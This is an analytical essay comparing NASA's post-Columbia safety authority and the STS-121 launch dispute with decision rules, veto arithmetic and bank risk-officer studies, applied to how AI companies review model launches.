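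The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. In 1990 government auditors had found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check, and the board found that the problem persisted. A safety engineer might have had to ask for money for more foam tests from the manager whose launch those tests could delay. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but the board concluded that this did not reflect reality.

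The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would independently verify that a shuttle was ready and alone could waive technical requirements, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture*. A task force had suggested in 2002 that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" to the readiness certificate, which would have let it stop any launch. The board thought this scheme imperfect but agreed that independent safety staff should be able to stop flight preparations.

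### Technical authority

NASA adopted the separate funding but kept the final decision with its administrator. NASA (2013) traced both its system of "technical authority" and its protection of dissent to the board's report. A technical authority is someone outside a programme's management who is formally responsible for overseeing its engineering, safety or medical standards.

Under the programme rules that NASA (2024) issued as an interim directive, this responsibility passes from the administrator to the associate administrator, the agency's top civil servant, and then to the chief engineer and the head of safety. These two officials and the directors of NASA's centres pass it on to individuals who are not funded by the programme they oversee. Managers at their own centre, not the programme's managers, sign their performance appraisals. However, the programme manager must agree to the appointment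 of the programme's engineering authority, and so has some influence over who checks the programme.

The directive was due to expire in December 2025, and NASA listed the requirements it updated as in effect until August 2026, so details may have changed.

The technical authorities must formally agree before NASA accepts a residual risk to safety or to a mission's success. If the risk is to people, the astronauts or their representative must also consent to it, and the responsible manager must formally accept it. The technical authorities do not have a final veto, because a dispute that cannot be settled at a lower level goes to the administrator, who can overrule them.

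In May 2026 Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, also became chief engineer, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026). He now holds two posts in this chain, so an engineer who lost an appeal to him as chief engineer could face him again at the next level. Under the 2024 rules, the associate administrator also chairs the council that oversees NASA's largest programmes, which gives him reason to care about their schedules. NASA's outside safety panel had recently listed independence from cost and schedule pressure as the first of four principles for technical authority, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

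### From a disagreement to the administrator

Suppose an engineer on a rocket programme thinks a fuel valve needs more testing, but the programme manager wants to go ahead without it. NASA's rules give the engineer three choices: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or raise a formal dissent. To dissent formally, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the engineer must consider the matter important enough for more senior managers to review and must specifically ask for a recorded decision.

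| Step | Who acts | What they must write down |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the dissent | The engineer, in coordination with the manager | The dissent, which goes to managers at least two levels above the original decision |
| Set out the dispute | The engineer and the manager together, if there is time | The facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and their recommendations |
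| Decide | The next level of management | The decision, which goes to the engineer and the notified managers and into the programme's records |
| Appeal | The engineer, level by level, as far as the administrator | No further document specified |

In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. A centre director can also ask for a faster route to the administrator.

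The joint document is the best part of this procedure. The engineer and the manager might agree that the valve stuck twice in 40 tests but disagree about whether cold weather caused it, so the next manager knows what to investigate. A representative of each view must approve the document, so the programme manager cannot quietly soften the objection before it reaches senior managers. The Google reviewers who opposed launching Bard apparently had no such protection when their manager edited their report.

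The rules are weaker on timing. NASA tries to settle a dispute before anyone acts on the decision, but the programme manager may "proceed at risk" in the meantime if this seems best for the programme, and must tell the next level of management. That is reasonable for ordering valves, which the programme can discard later, but it would make little sense for a launch. The rules do not expressly exclude launches, but technical authorities must separately agree to residual risks, which should prevent a manager from launching this way.

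### STS-121: no-go, but no appeal

NASA added the dissent procedure to its programme rules in 2007. It had tested the underlying idea a year earlier on STS-121, the second shuttle flight after the Columbia disaster.

On the first, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam had broken off a wind deflector on Discovery's fuel tank. NASA removed the deflectors but left 37 "ice-frost ramps", foam covers over metal brackets on the tank. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp in flight weighed 0.09 pounds (41 grams). According to computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds (91 grams) could break away and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. NASA had tried a new design, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, Spaceflight Now reported, so managers kept the old one.

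Engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", which meant that catastrophic damage was probable over about 100 flights, although NASA planned only about 17 more (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). No shuttle had previously flown with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

The readiness review ended on 17 June after two days of argument. When Bill Gerstenmaier, NASA's head of space operations, polled the review board, everyone was "go" except Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer. Some engineers outside the board also objected, including a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centres that considered the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

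O'Connor and Scolese (2006), in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, said that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight. If foam badly damaged the heat shield, the crew might be unable to repair it, and NASA would lose Discovery. But O'Connor and Scolese did not think the crew would die. Foam could not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the astronauts could look for damage. If they found too much, they could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle or Russian Soyuz capsules collected them.

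The certificate stated in print that the signer was "go" for flight. Both men wrote on it by hand that they were no-go but did not object to the launch. O'Connor explained that he voted no because he thought the shuttle programme should not accept such a risk on its own authority, and he wanted the decision to go to the top of NASA. The administrator, Michael Griffin, had attended the review and accepted the risk there, so the two men had nobody left at NASA to appeal to. They could have resigned or protested publicly, but O'Connor said he was not going to "throw my badge down" over a danger to the vehicle.

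Griffin gave his reasons at a press conference the same day (NASA, *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing*, 2006). Shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps, and the ramps had never destroyed one. The models predicted worse foam loss than NASA had seen, so he thought they were too pessimistic. He also thought a hurried redesign might be more dangerous than the old ramps, and NASA had to finish the space station before the shuttles retired in 2010. He admitted that he would have had to think harder about launching if the crew could not have sheltered on the station.

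The flight record was weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the ramps had a 1% chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, NASA would have had about a 32% chance of completing 114 flights without such a loss. NASA had also changed the tank by removing the wind deflectors, though engineers did not expect this to affect the ramps much. But at a 1% risk per flight, the chance of losing a shuttle over 16 more flights would be only about 15%, which supports Griffin's objection to the word "probable".

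The shelter plan had a weakness too, because the rescue shuttle would have used the same type of ramp. NASA would have had to launch it soon after learning that foam had crippled Discovery. O'Connor agreed that this would be a hard decision, though the Soyuz capsules gave NASA another option.

Griffin also defended his right to decide. "Advisors advise," he said, and he argued that if NASA flew only when everyone agreed, it would not need an administrator. That is a fair argument against requiring hundreds of engineers to agree, but it is less convincing against giving one or two senior safety officials a veto, which is roughly what the "three keys" proposal would have done. Still, O'Connor might have voted differently if his vote alone could have grounded the shuttle. A safety official who can only advise is free to record every serious doubt, while one with a veto may keep quiet about doubts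 that don't seem worth stopping a launch for.

### Why the safe flight proves little

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July. Both sides had expected the shuttle to return safely, so the landing does not show that Griffin was right and the objectors were wrong.

Suppose the objectors believed that each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, while Griffin believed it was 1 in 10,000. An outsider who started out thinking each side equally likely to be right should still give the objectors a 49.75% chance after one safe flight. A disaster would have been much stronger evidence for the objectors, but it would not have proved the decision wrong, since a reasonable gamble can turn out badly.

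I think the decision was defensible given what Griffin knew in June, which is the fairer basis for judging it, mainly because the crew could have taken shelter on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Risking the shuttle itself was a closer call. His argument about the 2010 deadline should make us more cautious, because the Columbia investigators had listed schedule pressure among the causes of that accident.

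### Where the comparison with AI launches fails

Griffin, like OpenAI's chief executive, could launch against his safety advisers' advice. NASA's openness is the most useful thing an AI company could copy. NASA told reporters about the two no-go votes on the day the review ended, two weeks before the planned launch, and O'Connor and Scolese then explained their reasons themselves. If Heron's developer did the same, outsiders could question the decision while the company still had time to change it.

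But STS-121 is a poor precedent for overriding a warning that a model could kill people. O'Connor and Scolese dropped their opposition because they thought the astronauts could survive even if the shuttle was lost. Someone who fears that Heron will help a terrorist make a biological weapon usually has no such reassurance, since the company cannot take back Heron's answers.

The people in danger are also different, because astronauts consent to the risk and the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not.

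NASA could also learn more from a safe flight than an AI company can from a launch with no apparent harm. Its engineers could photograph the discarded tank and inspect Discovery's heat shield to see how close the foam had come to causing a disaster. Heron's developer might see no attacks in the first month and still not know whether its safeguards had worked or whether someone was partway through building a weapon.

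## How the decision rule changes the number of mistakes

A company that reviews its launches can err by launching an unsafe model or by blocking a safe one. Giving a safety official a veto makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining the judgements of people who sometimes make mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project needs everyone's approval, so even two colleagues of equal rank count as a hierarchy if each holds a veto. In a "polyarchy", one person's approval is enough. Hierarchies approve fewer bad projects than polyarchies, but also fewer good ones.

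### One hundred proposed launches

Suppose a company proposes 100 launches, 5 of them unsafe. A reviewer blocks 80% of the unsafe launches and 10% of the safe ones. The reviewer's miss rate, m, is the share of unsafe launches the reviewer lets through, here 0.2. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe launches the reviewer blocks, here 0.1.

Suppose a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes errors independently of the first. If either can block a launch, an unsafe launch goes ahead only when both miss the danger, which happens with probability m × m. A safe launch goes ahead only when neither raises a false alarm. If the company instead stops a launch only when both object, a single miss lets an unsafe launch through, but a safe launch is blocked only when both raise false alarms.

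| Rule | Chance that an unsafe launch goes ahead | Chance that a safe launch stops | Unsafe launches that go ahead, out of 5 | Safe launches that stop, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | m = 20% | f = 10% | 1 | 9.5 |
| Either of two reviewers can block | m² = 4% | 1 − (1 − f)² = 19% | 0.2 | 18.05 |
| Both reviewers must object | 1 − (1 − m)² = 36% | f² = 1% | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| One reviewer, but the chief executive overrides half of all objections at random | m + (1 − m)/2 = 60% | f/2 = 5% | 3 | 4.75 |

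Giving two reviewers a veto, rather than relying on a single reviewer, prevents 0.8 more unsafe launches but blocks 8.55 more safe ones. The second veto is worth having if an unsafe launch does more than about 11 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that might help someone start an epidemic easily meets that condition, but an update that might make a chatbot long-winded doesn't. Blocking a safe launch often only delays it, which reduces the harm the veto does.

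Whether a second veto is worthwhile also depends on what share of proposed launches are unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe, allowing an unsafe launch would have to be about 56 times as bad as blocking a safe one to justify the second veto. A chief executive who believes the company's models are almost always safe can therefore sincerely regard a second veto as a waste of time, though that belief may be wrong.

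Random overrides are hard to defend because they let through more unsafe launches than requiring both reviewers to object, and they also block more safe ones. The single reviewer objects to 13.5 launches in every 100, and 9.5 of those objections are mistaken. If the chief executive overrode half of the objections by tossing a coin, about 70% of the overrides would be correct, so the executive might never notice that the number of unsafe launches had tripled from 1 to 3.

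*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees, including how many members should have to agree and how much the extra reviewing costs. With three independent reviewers and a majority vote, the company in the example would launch 0.52 unsafe models and block 2.66 safe ones. Both figures are lower than with a single reviewer, but the company has to pay for three reviews.

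Anthropic's two approving officers come closest to the rule under which either can block. So do a hospital's review board and the officials who can reject a study the board has approved. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to requiring two objections if its chief executive looks closely at a launch only when the Safety Advisory Group objects.

### Two reviewers, one test report

The benefit of a second reviewer depends heavily on whether the two reviewers make errors independently. Sah and Stiglitz assume that people's errors are uncorrelated, as Csaszar (2012) explains in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*. Two people who read the same safeguards report will often make the same errors. If they always did, the second veto would change nothing, and the company would still launch 1 unsafe model and block 9.5 safe ones.

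A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose the tests fail to reveal the danger in 15% of unsafe models, so every reviewer who relies on them misses it. Each reviewer also misses some other unsafe models independently, which brings each one's miss rate up to 20%. A second veto then reduces unsafe launches from 1 to about 0.76, less than a third of the reduction if all misses were independent, which would bring the number down to 0.2. If the reviewers' false alarms are still independent, perhaps because each worries about different things, the company still blocks 18 safe launches.

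Coast IRB's unanimous mistake suggests that it would help more if the second reviewer ran different tests than if a third person read the same report.

### Executives who know more, and reviewers who stop looking

A chief executive may study each objection instead of overriding at random. If the executive judges as well as the reviewer does, the result is the same as requiring both to object, with 1.8 unsafe launches and 0.95 blocked safe ones. A better-informed executive might overrule 95% of the mistaken objections and only 5% of the correct ones, in which case the company would launch 1.2 unsafe models and block about 0.5 safe ones. That is better than letting the reviewer decide alone unless an unsafe launch is more than 45 times as bad as a blocked safe one.

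But even a perfect override can't reduce unsafe launches below 1, because the executive only considers launches the reviewer objected to. To catch the unsafe launch the reviewer missed, the executive would have to examine the other launches too.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse, and the subordinate has real authority without any formal right to decide.

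Overwork and urgency both make a boss more likely to approve whatever arrives. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Likewise, if Heron's safety committee first sees the safeguards report the evening before launch, the people who wrote the report have most of the real authority.

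A well-informed boss also has a drawback, which is that her subordinate investigates less. Let E be the probability that the boss learns enough to choose for herself, and b the subordinate's benefit from getting the project he prefers. He keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E) × b. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward for extra effort falls from 0.8b to 0.4b. If their interests differ enough, he also tells the boss less, since anything he tells her makes it easier for her to overrule him.

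A safety reviewer might respond in the same way. Suppose the executive overrides half of the reviewer's objections, so the reviewer stops running the slowest tests and catches only 50% of unsafe launches instead of 80%. The number of unsafe launches rises from 3 to 3.75. The extra 0.75 would not appear in any count of overrides, because the reviewer never objected. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts how often bosses overrule subordinates must correct for self-censorship. A company might report no overrides because its executive always accepts objections, or because its reviewers have stopped raising them.

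The theory fits launch reviews imperfectly because it concerns subordinates who propose projects they would enjoy, while reviewers object to other people's projects. A reviewer who expects resistance might investigate harder to build a case that nobody can dismiss. Professional pride and the chance to sign a dissent also give a reviewer some reason to do the work, even if the objection fails. But one reviewer's silence in the eteplirsen dispute suggests that the danger is real.

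A veto keeps a reviewer's effort from being wasted, but when two reviewers have vetoes, each may put in less effort if they rely on the other to be careful. If each caught only 60% of unsafe launches, an average of 0.8 unsafe launches would get through, only slightly fewer than with one careful reviewer. The company would be better off having each reviewer write a verdict before seeing the other's.

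### The unilateralist's curse

When several companies, rather than one, can each release something dangerous, the most optimistic company in effect makes the decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. All of the scientists are trying to judge what is best for everyone, but the one who most underestimates the danger makes the decision for the group.

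If each of n parties has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In one of the paper's examples, the action's true value is −1 and each party's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. One party alone would go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four parties the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

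The same formula can be used to estimate how much good one careful AI company can do. Suppose four companies have each built an equally unsafe model, and each has one reviewer who blocks 80% of unsafe launches. The chance that at least one company launches is 59%. If one company adds a second independent veto, the chance falls only to 51%, but if all four do, it falls to 15%. This supports Anthropic's argument that a company can't do much by holding back alone. It also supports rules that bind every developer, since the same precaution achieves far more when everyone takes it.

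The curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block a proposal, the most pessimistic party decides, and the group blocks too many good proposals. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If five reviewers with a 10% false-alarm rate each held a veto, they would block about 39 of the 95 safe launches in the earlier example. They would let through almost no unsafe launches, but the company would have a strong incentive to bypass the reviewers.

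One remedy is a majority vote, which did nearly as well as perfect knowledge in the paper's simulations with five parties. Another is for each party to consider that it may be the outlier. Before using a veto, a reviewer would imagine that every colleague favours launching and ask whether the objection still seems right. This is sensible if the colleagues have studied the same evidence, but bad advice if the reviewer has run a test the others haven't seen. The Challenger engineers, for example, had good reason to trust their own judgement over their managers'.

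Bostrom and colleagues admit that deferring to the group might not have improved history. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this point. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the mavericks who were right better than the ones who were wrong. Even if leaks and scientific heresies have mostly turned out well, we can infer little from them about releasing dangerous models, because people can usually abandon a bad theory but can't recall copied weights.

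### What happened at mutual funds

Csaszar tested Sah and Stiglitz's predictions on 609 American mutual funds, which made 153,457 decisions to buy a stock between late 2004 and early 2007. He used descriptions by the research firm Morningstar to work out how each fund made its decisions. Of these funds, 324 had one manager each, 233 required several managers to agree on each purchase, and 52 let each of several managers buy alone.

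He counted buying a stock as a mistake if it then did worse than the average stock the fund might have bought, and not buying it as a mistake if it did better. To compare funds that chose from different stocks, he measured each fund's mistakes against those of 100,000 randomly generated portfolios.

The results matched the theory. After Csaszar adjusted for differences such as size, funds whose managers could buy alone bought 30 to 50% more stocks than funds that required agreement. They missed about 0.16 standard deviations fewer good stocks and bought about 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations more bad ones. Funds with one manager fell in between, but their differences from the funds that required agreement were not statistically significant.

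The two kinds of mistake added up to almost the same total for all three types of fund. Changing the decision rule changed the mix of mistakes without making the funds better at picking stocks. The mix matters little to a fund, because missing a dollar of profit is as bad as losing a dollar, but it would matter a lot to an AI company if one unsafe launch could do more harm than dozens of needless delays.

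The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI launches, because it follows from simple probability and showed up even in stock-picking, where luck has a large influence. The size of the effect does not carry over. Decision rules and the other factors Csaszar measured explained less than 3% of the variation in either kind of mistake. The funds also chose their own rules, so cautious managers may have preferred to decide together. A fund learns within months whether a stock has done well, while an AI company may never learn that a model it blocked was safe.

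### Risk managers at American banks

Banks are a closer comparison, since their traders can profit from risks that eventually ruin the company. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. It builds a six-part index of how much standing each bank gave its risk managers. Four parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

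Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself. In an earlier draft (2010) covering 74 banks from 2000 to 2008, they estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a large fall in tail risk, of 0.62 standard deviations.

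It is less clear that the risk managers caused it. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation, because banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management afterwards, even though we might expect them to have strengthened it. Their statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

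The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to add these safeguards with banks that already had them, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither safeguard reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that adding a chief risk officer increased it.

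Both studies could be right, because Balasubramanyan and her co-authors tested whether a bank had a risk officer and a committee, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how important they were. A bank that appoints a risk officer only to satisfy the law can give the job to someone junior whom the traders ignore. An AI company could do the same with a safety officer, so outsiders would learn more from the officer's rank, pay and access to the board than from the title. Neither study measured whether the risk officer could stop a trade, so the banks' experience supports giving safety staff more standing but doesn't show whether they should have a veto.
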